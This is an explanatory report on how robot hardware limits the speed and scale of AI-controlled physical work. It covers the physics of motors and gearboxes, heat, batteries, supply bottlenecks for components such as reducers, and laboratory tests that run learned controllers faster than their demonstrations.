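# How robot hardware and its manufacture limit the speed and scale of AI action in the physical world

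## What an AI system needs in order to act physically

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under a computer's control. Robots include humanoids, four-legged quadrupeds, arms bolted to factory floors, wheeled vehicles and drones. For decades engineers programmed most robots motion by motion. Many newer ones run on a learned controller (or policy), a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movement commands. These controllers have improved a great deal within a few years, but hardware takes longer to scale up. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that software can be copied almost instantly, while every robot has to be assembled in a factory from physical components.

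An AI system that could plan any physical task would still be limited by how much its machines can move, and even a huge fleet of robots would achieve little if poor control made them drop things. Roboticists, investors and economists disagree about whether hardware or control is holding physical action back today, and following their disagreement requires some knowledge of what is inside a robot.

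### From camera image to moving limb

When a humanoid lifts a cardboard box off a shelf, cameras in its head, and on some models in its palms, capture images of the scene. Its controller receives these images and an instruction in words. Many current controllers are vision-language-action models, which engineers build by taking a network already trained on pictures and text and adding a part that outputs movements. *π∗0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes one with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in its language-and-vision part and another 860 million in its movement part. The model takes images from three cameras and sends joint positions to a pair of six-jointed arms 50 times a second.

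*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the computing delay for a network of this size at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which is too long to compute each command separately. Controllers therefore output a "chunk", a short run of future movements. A hand moving at one metre per second covers ten centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the scene has changed by the time the chunk is ready. The robot can stand still while the network computes, which is accurate but slow, or it can keep moving based on an old image, which causes jerks where one chunk meets the next. Larger models generalise better and follow instructions more reliably, but they react later. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) proposes avoiding this trade-off by taking the large model out of the fast control loop.

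Figure, an American humanoid maker, uses layers for a similar reason. According to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, a second layer turns images, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and a small third network keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second.

Those commands go to the actuators, the units that move the joints. An actuator usually combines a motor, a gearbox or screw, a position sensor, and drive electronics that push current through the motor. Electric motors spin fast but with little torque (turning force), so a reducer, a precision gearbox between the motor and the limb, trades speed for torque. *AGILOped* (2025), which presents an open-source research humanoid, describes an actuator whose motor turns 36 times for each turn of the joint.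 The joint can exert up to 40 newton-metres, roughly enough to hold four kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm. A unit with a wider motor and a 1:7 gearbox reaches a similar peak torque but weighs twice as much.

Reducers come in three main types. According to Denain and Rivière, designers tend to put planetary gearboxes in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, cycloidal ones in elbows, and compact strain wave gears in wrists and fingers. Some humanoid limbs instead use a planetary roller screw, a threaded part that turns the motor's rotation into a strong straight push.

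Once the arms close on the box, sensors have to send information back to the controller. An encoder measures the angle of each motor shaft; the one in AGILOped's actuators distinguishes 65,536 positions per turn. An inertial measurement unit, a motion sensor of the kind found in phones, detects the body tipping forward as the arms take the box's weight. Touch sensors in the fingertips detect contact, in Figure's case from a force of about three grams. A motor can also serve as a force sensor. In actuators with light, low-friction gearing, the current is closely proportional to the force, so designers can leave out dedicated force sensors, as the roboticist Scott Kuindersma explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). The controller uses all these readings to correct its next commands, and the loop repeats.

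A battery powers all of a robot's components. AGILOped runs for 1.5 to 2.5 hours on a charge. The robot in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025), a 16-kilogram machine with 3D-printed cycloidal gearboxes, runs for about 30 minutes.

Actuators, the parts that move a robot, account for the largest share of the cost of a humanoid's parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* attributes 40 to 60 percent of that cost to actuators, 10 to 20 percent to sensors, 10 to 15 percent to computing, and 5 to 10 percent each to the structure and the battery. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 main actuators. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in the body and another 50 in its latest hands.

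### Two meanings of "fast"

The speed of AI action in the physical world can mean two things. The first is how fast a single machine works, such as how long it takes to move a box and turn to the next. The second is how fast the number of machines grows, which analysts usually express as a doubling time, the time a quantity such as annual robot production takes to double.

Every compatible robot can download a better controller, making the whole fleet faster the same day. Adding robots takes longer because it requires factories and parts. Even a fleet that doubles every year, which is quick for heavy machinery, needs more than three years to grow tenfold.

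A robot's agility on video is a poor guide to how efficiently it works or how easily it takes on new tasks. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, builds humanoids that do backflips, but its founder and chief executive, Wang Xingxing, conceded in a speech that they work less efficiently than people and need retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*).

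### Physical output as a product of four factors

A simple identity connects the two speeds:

*physical output = number of machines × hours running × tasks attempted per hour × share that succeed*

The last two factors together give throughput, the number of tasks a running machine completes per hour. Researchers measure it directly. *SuperSuit* (2026), for instance, computes it as

$$R = \frac{3600\,p}{\bar{\tau}}$$

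where *p* is the share of trials that succeed and τ̄ is the average length of a trial in seconds. The clock keeps running through timeouts, safety stops and the time it takes to reset after a failure, so a robot that works briskly between long stoppages scores badly, as it should.

Take an invented example. A company runs 10,000 robots for 16 hours a day. Each attempts 60 tasks an hour and succeeds in 90 percent of them:

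10,000 × 16 × 60 × 0.9 = 8.64 million tasks a day

What would it take to double each factor?

| Factor | Start | What doubling takes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 10,000 | Another 10,000 robots, with 200,000 to 400,000 main actuators | Mostly hardware; software through demand |
| Hours running per day | 16 | Impossible: 24 hours is the ceiling, a gain of one half | Both: charging, heat and wear; stoppages that need a person |
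| Attempts per hour | 60 | An average attempt of 30 seconds instead of 60 | Both: motor speed and torque; computing delay and caution |
| Share that succeed | 0.9 | Impossible: 1.0 is the ceiling, a gain of one ninth | Both: judgement and accuracy; hands and touch sensors |

Sixteen hours a day is already a demanding assumption, since a robot with AGILOped's battery life would need seven to eleven full batteries to run that long. The robot would also have to withstand wear. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that making a robot that does a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years; Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. If every attempt in the example bent a wire ten times, the wire would reach 20 million bends in under six years.

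A robot's success rate can double only if it starts below one half. New controllers often start there on hard tasks, so better software can multiply their output without extra hardware. When the success rate is already near its maximum, further gains have to come from elsewhere, such as speed. In Physical Intelligence's laundry tests, throughput kept rising with training even though the success rate had little room left to rise. The test counted a T-shirt as a success if the robot folded and stacked it within 200 seconds, so a faster robot could complete more shirts an hour with the same success rate.

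The factors also affect one another, so improving reliability can raise output by more than the increase in the success rate. Suppose that in the invented fleet a successful attempt takes 40 seconds and a failed one, including recovery, takes 240, which keeps the average at 60 seconds. Eliminating failures would raise the success rate by only a ninth, but it would also cut the average attempt to 40 seconds. Daily output would therefore rise by two thirds, from 8.64 to 14.4 million tasks.

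### What makes a constraint binding

A constraint is binding if loosening it would raise output now and loosening the others would not. The identity can't be used to find the binding constraint, because it multiplies its factors, so an increase in any of them raises the total. Binding constraints are found within the factors, where the scarcest input limits output. Suppose suppliers can deliver gearboxes for 12,000 robots a year and roller screws for 30,000. The factory can make only 12,000 robots, and a second screw plant would not change that. If gearbox output then tripled, to enough for 36,000 robots, screws would become the binding constraint and limit production to 30,000.

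Orders are one of these inputs. A manufacturer with all the parts it needs will still build few robots if they cannot do enough useful work to sell, and in that case software limits how many robots are built. There are signs of this today. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60 percent of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

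The same machine can face different constraints in different tasks. Quanta Magazine reports that Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves fluidly when it touches only the floor but very slowly when it grasps car parts. Robot arms are stiff and heavy compared with human ones, so a small error at speed can crush or knock over whatever they touch. Moving slowly compensates for poor control of force. The motors could go faster, but the combination of heavy limbs, sparse touch sensing and controllers that mostly learn positions instead of forces limits the robot's speed.

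The bottleneck also moves over time. Tesla raised production of Optimus roughly tenfold within months in 2026, then struggled with the robot's intricate hands and with automated equipment on its production lines, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Even a constraint that looks absolute may take a long time to limit production. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an economy-wide example. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

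### Two positions and the evidence that could settle them

The first position is that robot bodies are already good enough and that controllers hold them back. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that "hardware is not the bottleneck", and the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that people who blame the hardware are making excuses. Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* summarises a 2025 speech in which Wang said much the same, and eWeek's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment'* reports that in August 2026 he again named AI models as the industry's biggest bottleneck. Wang sells robot bodies, so his praise of them calls for some caution.

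The second position is that parts and factories set the limit. J.P. Morgan calls near-term progress "supply constrained" in The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*. In a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *這項關鍵零組件供應不足 有礙美國在人形機器人競賽中贏過中國*, the head of the Texan manufacturer Apptronik describes a humanoid as a network of actuators, which are in short supply in the United States. The company has had to design about 80 different actuators for one robot. Denain and Rivière hold a milder version of this position. They think reducers come closest to being a binding constraint, but only at volumes far above the roughly 16,000 humanoids they estimate factories built in 2025.

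These positions conflict less than they seem to. Binder and Tedrake are talking mainly about what one machine could do with a better controller, while J.P. Morgan is talking about how many machines American factories can produce in the next few years. J.P. Morgan also lists "the brain" as a bottleneck, alongside hands, actuators and production capacity. TechNode (2026) reported that in February 2026 Wang named both kinds of limit, citing controllers that generalise poorly and production lines for core components that yield too few good parts.

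Demonstration videos cannot settle the question. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot handle. Other kinds of evidence are more informative, though each covers only part of the identity. The physics of motors and gears limits how fast a single machine can move, and laboratory tests that run a learned controller at increasing speeds show what fails first. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, replaces the controller but keeps the same body, so it comes close to a direct test of which of the two is the limit. Records from working fleets include the operating hours and failures that laboratory tests leave out.

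Dividing the world's current annual output of a part by the number each robot needs gives the maximum number of robots that could be built in a year if all of that output went to robots. Supply interruptions show how quickly manufacturers work around a missing part, and past production ramp-ups show how fast output of complex machines has grown under pressure. Growth models estimate what would happen if robots built the factories that build more robots, which has no precedent. Their results depend heavily on assumptions about production methods and delays.

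## The physics of motors and gears: how fast one robot can move

How fast a joint can move depends on how much torque its motor produces, how much inertia that torque has to overcome, and how soon the motor overheats. The same few short equations link these quantities in every electric robot, whatever its controller, although a better controller can work closer to the limits they set.

### Torque, current and heat

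An electric motor's torque is proportional to the current in its windings. The windings resist the current and heat up, and the heating power grows with the square of the current:

$$\tau = k_t I \qquad\qquad P = I^2 R = \frac{R}{k_t^2}\,\tau^2$$

Here *τ* is the torque, *I* the current, *R* the resistance of the windings and *k_t* a constant of the motor. Doubling the torque therefore produces four times the heat. The motor heats up even when it holds a load still and does no mechanical work.

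*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for actuator heating in the Unitree Go2, a 16-kilogram quadruped. Holding 10 newton-metres at a hip or thigh joint produces about 49 watts of heat, and holding 20 produces about 198. Each actuator absorbs 421 joules for every degree it warms. If no heat escaped, an actuator starting at 25 °C would reach the robot's shutdown temperature of about 86 °C in just under nine minutes at 10 newton-metres and in about two minutes at 20.

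The problem also gets worse as the motor heats up. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so the same current produces roughly a quarter more heat at 86 °C than at 25 °C. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026), which tested a sprinting quadruped, adds that heat weakens the motor's magnetic field, so each ampere produces less torque.

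For this reason motors have two torque ratings. Continuous torque is what a motor can hold without overheating, and peak torque is what it can give briefly. The leg actuator in *Cycloidal Quasi-Direct Drive Actuator Designs with Learning-based Torque Estimation for Legged Robotics* (2024) is rated for 40 newton-metres continuous and 120 peak, so it produces nine times as much heat at its peak. Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, objects that makers often advertise peak figures without saying how long a joint can sustain them or in what posture.

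A motor can safely exceed its continuous rating in bursts as long as its average heat stays within what it can shed. The shoulder motors of the arm in *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019) could shed 40 watts of heat with a fan running. Ordinary picking and placing without a load used 20 watts of that capacity, leaving the other 20 for short bursts.

### What a gearbox changes

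A gearbox with ratio *N* multiplies the motor's torque by *N* and divides its speed by *N*. It also makes the motor's own inertia feel *N*² times larger at the joint. To speed up the joint, the motor has to speed up *N* times as much, and the gearbox multiplies the torque that this takes by *N* again. Leaving out friction and gravity, the joint's acceleration is

$$\alpha = \frac{N\,\tau_m}{J_L + N^2 J_m}$$

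where *τ_m* is the motor's torque, *J_L* the inertia of the limb and its load, and *J_m* the inertia of the motor's rotor. At a low ratio, little torque reaches the joint. At a high ratio, the motor spends most of its effort spinning up its own rotor. Acceleration peaks where the two terms in the denominator are equal:

$$N = \sqrt{J_L / J_m}$$

*Leveraging Natural Load Dynamics with Variable Gear-ratio Actuators* (2024) derives the same ratio and shows that it suits only acceleration. The best ratio for holding a load still against gravity is the highest available, because the torque the motor must supply is proportional to 1/*N* and the heat it produces is proportional to 1/*N*². A fixed gearbox therefore can't be ideal for both accelerating a load and holding it still.

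### A worked joint

A motor with a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² and a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates an arm with an inertia of 0.25 kg·m² fastest through a gear ratio of √(0.25/0.0001), or 50. The gears raise the torque at the joint to 50 newton-metres. They also multiply the rotor's effective inertia by 50², to 0.25 kg·m², so the total inertia is 0.5 kg·m² and the arm accelerates at 100 rad/s².

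For the quickest quarter turn from rest to rest, the motor pushes at full torque for half the angle *θ* and brakes at full torque for the other half. This takes

$$t = 2\sqrt{\theta/\alpha} = 2\sqrt{1.57/100} \approx 0.25 \text{ seconds}$$

Halfway through, the joint turns at 12.5 rad/s and the motor at nearly 6,000 revolutions per minute. The table shows the results for other gear ratios with the same motor and arm.

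| Gear ratio | Acceleration (rad/s²) | Quarter turn (s) | Peak motor speed (rpm) | Rotor inertia felt at the joint (kg·m²) | Heat when holding a load (50:1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 20 | 0.56 | 270 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 25:1 | 80 | 0.28 | 2,700 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 50:1 | 100 | 0.25 | 6,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100:1 | 80 | 0.28 | 10,700 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Movement time changes fairly little around the optimal gear ratio. Going from 50:1 to 25:1 makes the movement only 12 percent slower and cuts the rotor inertia felt at the joint to a quarter, but the motor then produces four times as much heat when holding a load.

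Halving the movement time to an eighth of a second requires four times the acceleration and so four times the torque, which makes the motor produce heat 16 times as fast. The movement lasts half as long, so it produces eight times as much heat in total. A robot that repeats the movement without pausing has to shed heat 16 times as fast as before.

The motor's peak speed would also double, to about 12,000 revolutions per minute, which is too fast for many motors. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, and as this voltage approaches the supply voltage, the motor becomes less able to accelerate. The 36:1 actuator in *AGILOped* reaches at most 11.5 rad/s on 48 volts with no load, so it is slightly too slow even for the original quarter-second turn.

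### Comparing the drives

*Compact Gearboxes for Modern Robotics*, by López García, Crispel and colleagues (2020), compares data sheets for strain wave, cycloidal and planetary gearboxes with ratios near 100:1. The table shows its figures alongside entries for two alternatives, quasi-direct drives and roller screws. A quasi-direct drive pairs a large motor with a low-ratio gearbox, usually planetary and 10:1 or less. The entries for these drives draw on *AthenaZero*, by Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), who built a two-armed research robot with them. The roller screw entries draw partly on *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*, by the machine-tool maker EMAG.

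Stiffness is the torque needed to twist the output by one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. Lost motion is the slack when the load reverses. One arcminute of slack lets the end of a 70-centimetre arm move 0.2 millimetres.

| Drive | Best efficiency | Stiffness (N·m per arcminute) and lost motion | Shock tolerance | Size for its strength | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain wave | 70–84% | 9–17; under 1 arcminute | Weak: teeth can skip | Lightest: about 100–210 N·m per kg | Thin, flexible toothed cup |
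| Cycloidal | 74–87% | 15–61; 1 arcminute or less | Strong | 64–161 N·m per kg | Very sensitive to small errors |
| Planetary, 100:1 | 92–94% | 8–10; 4 to 11 arcminutes | Below cycloidal | 35–62 N·m per kg | Relatively easy and cheap |
| Quasi-direct | 97% or more in the gears | Low; the controller has to supply it | Strong: the motor gives way | Light gearbox, heavy motor | Simple gears |
| Roller screw | High | High; several rollers share the load | Strong | More force in less space than a ball screw | Threads accurate to micrometres |

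Efficiency in use can be much lower than these best values. Oberneder, Landler and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of different parameters on selected properties of gears for robot-like systems*, analysed manufacturer data for about 1,000 gearboxes and found that all three types waste a larger share of the power under light loads. Strain wave gears were generally the least efficient. López García and colleagues expect their average efficiency to fall below 40 to 50 percent when speed and load change often, as they do in a robot working near people. The motor draws extra current to make up for the loss. Delivering the same torque through a gearbox that is 84 percent efficient instead of 94 percent raises the motor's heat by a quarter.

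Low gear ratios also let an arm move faster where it might hit something, because they reduce its effective mass, which is how heavy the arm acts in a collision. Morgan and colleagues measured this by swinging a one-kilogram pendulum into the wrist of their own robot, whose shoulders have 5:1 gearing, and into a Franka FR3, a common research arm with gearing of 80:1 or more. The effective mass was 0.83 kilograms for their robot and 3.3 kilograms for the Franka. An arm with a quarter of the effective mass can move twice as fast and hit with the same energy. Morgan and colleagues note that heavily geared arms therefore have to run far below their top speed around objects and people.

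Software can partly compensate for this mass by sensing contact and making the arm give way. But according to earlier work, it can reduce a motor's apparent inertia only by a factor of about four to six. It can also react only after contact has begun, so the initial impact depends on the arm's real inertia.

The design that gives AthenaZero its light touch also makes it less stiff and causes it to run hotter. A 1.8-kilogram load pulled its hand 12 millimetres off target on average, and the robot cannot hold more than two kilograms for long with its arm fully extended. Some designers compromise. The humanoid arm in *RAIPAL* (2026) uses 22:1 gearing in the upper arm and 7.33:1 in the forearm, where low inertia matters more.

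### Why precise gearing is hard to make

The smaller a gearbox is, the more accurately its teeth must be cut to give the same angular precision, in proportion to its size. At a radius of 25 millimetres, one arcminute of rotation moves a tooth by about 7 micrometres, a tenth of the width of a human hair. In a finger joint with gears of 5 millimetres radius, the same rotation moves a tooth by about 1.5 micrometres.

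Loose tolerances make the position of a robot's hand less precise. In *COMPAct*, Singh, Kapa and colleagues (2025) measured between 0.59 and 2.6 degrees of slack in 3D-printed planetary actuators, with efficiencies of 60 to 80 percent. On a 70-centimetre arm, that much slack in the shoulder joint alone would let the hand move by 7 to 32 millimetres.

Strain wave gears and cycloidal drives are both difficult to make precisely, for different reasons. A strain wave gear bends a thin toothed cup into an oval so that it meshes with a rigid ring at two opposite places. The cup has to be flexible enough to bend on every turn of the motor and accurate enough for many teeth to engage at once. In a cycloidal drive, a disc wobbles inside a ring of pins, and even small errors in the spacing of the parts make the torque uneven. Gearbox makers told López García and colleagues that smaller cycloidal units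 would require extreme precision and cost too much.

The strength of steel limits how much torque ordinary gear teeth can carry. The 2024 cycloidal actuator fits its gears inside the motor to save space. Its designers calculated that a planetary set would need six planet gears to carry the peak torque, too many to fit, and that its tooth surfaces would fail even at the continuous torque.

Roller screws are hard to make because their nuts need internal threads accurate to a few micrometres in a part seven to eight times as long as it is wide, according to EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts*. A tool that reaches so far into a narrow bore tends to bend and vibrate. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining*, an academic review, finds that this difficulty restricts the use of inverted roller screws, the variant with an especially long nut that humanoid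 designers favour. One alternative is the ball screw, which uses balls instead of threaded rollers. The ankle drive in *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026) uses ball screws to avoid a separate gearbox and keep weight away from the foot.

These limits come from current production methods and can change. Makers usually cut strain wave gears on precision machines, which is slow and requires a lot of capital. The German supplier Schaeffler plans to start pressing them into shape in 2027 (The Robot Report, *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027*, 2026). It expects this to shorten steps from minutes to seconds and cut manufacturing costs by more than 25 percent. Schaeffler has supplied over two million formed strain wave gears in the past ten years, so the process is proven, though humanoid joints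 are a new use for it.

### Delay and control bandwidth

Even with strong motors that stay cool, a robot needs sensor data to direct its movements. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid to swing along monkey bars. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, delivered new data ten times a second, and its controller issued commands 50 times a second. In the quarter second that the joint in the worked example takes to turn, such a robot would receive two or three scans and send about a dozen commands.

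Late information also makes a control loop unstable. If a limb vibrates and the correction arrives half a cycle late, the correction pushes in the wrong direction and strengthens the vibration. Half a cycle is 10 milliseconds at 50 cycles per second and 100 milliseconds at 5 cycles per second, so a longer delay causes this problem at a lower frequency. Engineers have to make the loop respond weakly to motion that fast, which leaves the robot less stiff and slower to correct errors. A loop's control bandwidth is the highest frequency it can follow.

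Mechanical parts limit bandwidth too. A springy part between the motor and limb cannot pass on movements much faster than its natural vibration. *Performance Analysis of Series Elastic Actuator based on Maximum Torque Transmissibility* (2019) shows that raising the gear ratio increases the torque available but also lowers the frequency at which the joint can deliver large torques.

Delay matters much less for movements that a robot can plan in advance. AthenaZero threw a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second along a path that took about five minutes to compute. Hitting a moving ball was harder because a swing two milliseconds early or late would miss, and the robot returned balls thrown at no more than 13.9 metres per second. It caught balls at up to 18.3 metres per second, but near that speed the ball often bounced out of the palm before the fingers closed. Morgan and colleagues attribute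 this to the limited bandwidth of the damping in the arm's control loop, not to a lack of motor power.

### Energy and power from a battery

A battery's stored energy limits how long a robot can work, and its maximum power limits how hard the robot can push at any moment.

A robot's running time is its stored energy divided by its average power. The Go2 draws 44 watts to keep its electronics running. Walking at one metre per second with five kilograms on its back, it drew 244 watts under one controller and 142 under another, or 42 percent less power for the same job. Working slowly can use more energy overall, because the robot draws the 44 watts for as long as the task lasts.

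Faster movement takes more energy per action. At its fastest, the joint in the worked example has about 39 joules of kinetic energy, half of it in the spinning rotor. Making the same turn in half the time raises this to 157 joules. A motor can act as a generator while braking and return part of the energy to the battery, but the energy lost to friction and to heat in the windings can't be recovered.

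Power limits sudden movements. When the monkey-bar robot jumped, its joints delivered up to 2.11 kilowatts, and its battery voltage fell from a nominal 51 volts to 34.7. A motor's top speed and maximum torque both fall with voltage, so the joints lost about a third of each during the jump. In early attempts, the jump drew so much current that the robot's electronics lost power. After Ongan and colleagues added the voltage drop to the training simulation and penalised it, the controller learned to jump without cutting power to the electronics, even though the battery was no stronger.

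### Fitting motors into a hand

All of these problems occur together in hands, where there is little space. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its volume, so as motors get smaller, torque falls much faster than width. AthenaZero uses 95-millimetre and 76-millimetre motors, both with 5:1 gearing. The larger motor produces 90 newton-metres at the joint, and the smaller produces 20. Higher gearing can recover torque in a finger, but it adds friction and reduces speed and sensitivity to touch.

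Small motors also have little room to cool. Chinese suppliers told DIGITIMES (*Humanoid robot mass production hits a thermal wall*) that humanoid joints usually have internal gaps of less than two millimetres, and that some hand parts leave under five cubic centimetres for cooling. They warned that a joint can lose 40 percent or more of its maximum torque when overheating triggers its thermal protection.

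Moving motors away from the joints they drive helps only partly. Morgan and colleagues put AthenaZero's hand motors in the torso and ran cables to the fingers, which made the hands light, but friction in the long cables limited how hard and how quickly the fingers could grip.

### How far today's robots are from the physical limits

Better software or factories cannot remove the square laws for heat and rotor inertia, but the numbers that go into them vary by product and can be improved. AthenaZero's shoulder actuator has a rated peak torque of 90 newton-metres and adds only 0.00625 kg·m² of rotor inertia. On paper, it could swing the arm of the worked example through a quarter turn in 0.13 seconds. The 50:1 motor would need 200 newton-metres at the joint to do the same in 0.125 seconds, because half of its torque goes into accelerating its own rotor.

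Even this robot does not use its motors fully, because its off-the-shelf electronics cap the current at 70 amperes, while the motors can briefly take 130. But it stands on a fixed base and runs from an external supply that can provide more than 14 kilowatts at its peak, so a walking robot could not simply copy this design.

Cooling can also raise the heat limit. Industry analysts told DIGITIMES that air cooling allows a humanoid about 30 minutes of high-intensity work, and that liquid cooling extends this three to five times but adds weight and uses more power. Changing the controller can sometimes achieve more without new parts. Carrying the same load, a Go2 overheated after 19 minutes under one controller but walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out, under another that Ségas and colleagues had trained to spread heat across the joints.

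## Laboratory tests: running learned controllers faster until something fails

A controller trained by imitation copies the timing of its demonstrations as well as their movements, so a robot trained on slow demonstrations moves slowly even if its motors can go faster. Since 2025, several laboratories have run such controllers faster than their demonstrations and watched what went wrong. Some failures came from the learned controller or the software that drives the joints, and others from the arm or the objects it was handling.

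### Why imitation makes robots slow

People record many demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot with a headset, a 3D mouse or a second arm. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even operators with more than 100 hours of practice could not move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. They could not see the scene from every side, had no sense of touch, and had to work through a differently shaped body that responded late. Slow robots are so common that researchers routinely play their demonstration videos at 2 to 10 times normal speed.

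*Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured how slowly operators moved in a standard set of simulated tasks. The operators used a third to two thirds of the movement that the robot's software allowed in each control step, while a machine-generated controller used nearly all of it. The operators also moved at about the same pace far from an object as close to it, so they were not slowing down just for the delicate parts.

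Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, trained a network on teleoperated demonstrations and on others in which a person moved a gripper by hand. They then used it to estimate how fast people moving the gripper by hand would have followed the teleoperators' paths. The typical estimate was 1.28 times the teleoperators' speed in transit and 1.57 times their speed around grasps and releases. Teleoperated robots therefore grasp slowly partly because their operators hesitate, and not only because the task requires care.

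### Speeding up the easy parts

Playing the learned movements faster makes the arm lag further behind its targets. As a result, the camera shows scenes that never occurred in training, and the controller's errors build on one another.

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several changes to address this. Its controller learns the positions the arm actually reached in the demonstrations, not the positions the operator commanded, because the gap between the two changes with speed. A stiffer tracking controller (the conventional software that turns target positions into motor commands) then follows those positions. The system slows down when it predicts a grasp or a complicated movement. It also keeps each new chunk of movements consistent with the last, unless the arm has strayed too far for the old plan to be useful.

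Arachchige and colleagues tested the system on seven real-world tasks, with ten trials each, using a Franka arm and a pair of UR5 arms. It was set to run at five times demonstration speed but achieved between 1.76 and 3.26 times. It succeeded in all ten trials of a baking task, four of ten at stacking cups and three of ten at folding cloth. A cruder controller, also set to five times demonstration speed, succeeded in nine, one and one trials of the same tasks. Both were running fast, so this comparison does not measure how much the speed itself reduced success. The system reached its highest speed-up in wiping a board, where it succeeded seven times and the cruder controller nine. The researchers suspect that the stiff tracking controller could not adapt to sustained contact at that speed.

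Guo and colleagues changed the training data instead. They trained an ordinary controller and sampled many possible actions from it at each moment of a demonstration. If the samples varied widely, the operators evidently had many acceptable ways to move, so the moment needed little precision, whereas close agreement meant it probably needed a lot. They then shortened the parts that needed little precision more than the rest and trained a new controller on the shortened demonstrations.

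In simulation, this roughly doubled the speed on average. Uniformly doubling the speed of the training data also worked well on the two tasks where it was tested. Success rose slightly, perhaps because a shorter task leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. Uniform tripling failed, and with one type of controller, success at passing a cube between two arms fell from 72 to 47 percent. On a real two-armed robot, speed sometimes determined whether the task was possible. With a conveyor belt running at double speed, one controller trained at the original pace handled 7 of 30 bags, and its accelerated version handled 27.

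The method did less well in an outside test. Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026), in *EgoSpeedUp*, rebuilt it for two other tasks, straightening a rope and carrying stacked blocks. Successful attempts were 2.6 times as fast, but the success rate fell from 57.5 to 40 percent. With 40 trials per method, part of that drop could be chance. Assuming failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the faster robot completes more tasks per hour only if clearing up a failure takes less than about 15 seconds.

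### Measured delays and the steps that fail

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-VLA V2*, asked how fast a vision-language-action model could drive a real arm. They began by measuring the delays in their system, which combined a lightweight arm with off-the-shelf cameras. To measure the arm's lag, they made it sway next to a screen showing its commanded and reported positions, and filmed the arm and screen together with a high-speed camera.

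| Delay | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Between the camera's exposure and its timestamp | 55 |
| Between the timestamp and the arrival of the image | 33 |
| In the arm's reports of its joint positions | 50 |
| Between the arm's target and its actual motion | 150 |

The largest delay comes mostly from the arm's tracking controller. It pushes in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual position, so the arm must lag behind its target to move. With a 150-millisecond lag, a hand moving at half a metre per second is 7.5 centimetres behind, and one moving three times as fast is 22.5 centimetres behind. A higher gain, meaning a harder push for the same gap, would shorten the lag, but makers of light arms prefer lower gains for stability. Yang and colleagues kept the arm's controller unchanged and exaggerated the commands they sent to it, so that the lagging arm ended up close to the model's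 original target.

They then ran a shirt-folding controller at one, two and three times demonstration speed, with a person stepping in whenever it failed. Interventions rose sharply with speed, mostly while the controller was folding the two sleeves. That step needs precision and a particular speed, or the cloth slips. Most of the other movements tolerated three or even four times demonstration speed.

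The team gave a human operator a throttle instead of writing rules for when the robot should slow down. The operator sped the robot up when things looked safe and slowed it down when a failure seemed likely, while trying to beat a daily target time. Each night, the team trained a small network to imitate the operator's use of the throttle, so the next day began at a higher speed. The finished system came close to human pace at folding shirts, placing circuit boards in a fixture with about 0.2 millimetres of clearance, and assembling a latched fixture. The human comparison was lenient, though, because the people had to work at a comfortable speed and grip things the way the robot did, without shifting them within the hand.

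### An upper bound on execution speed

Yang and colleagues divide a robot's motion into two kinds of stretch. In a motion-bounded stretch, the arm is already at the highest speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) it can endure. In a control-bounded stretch, the arm could move faster, but it would then fail because its information would arrive too late.

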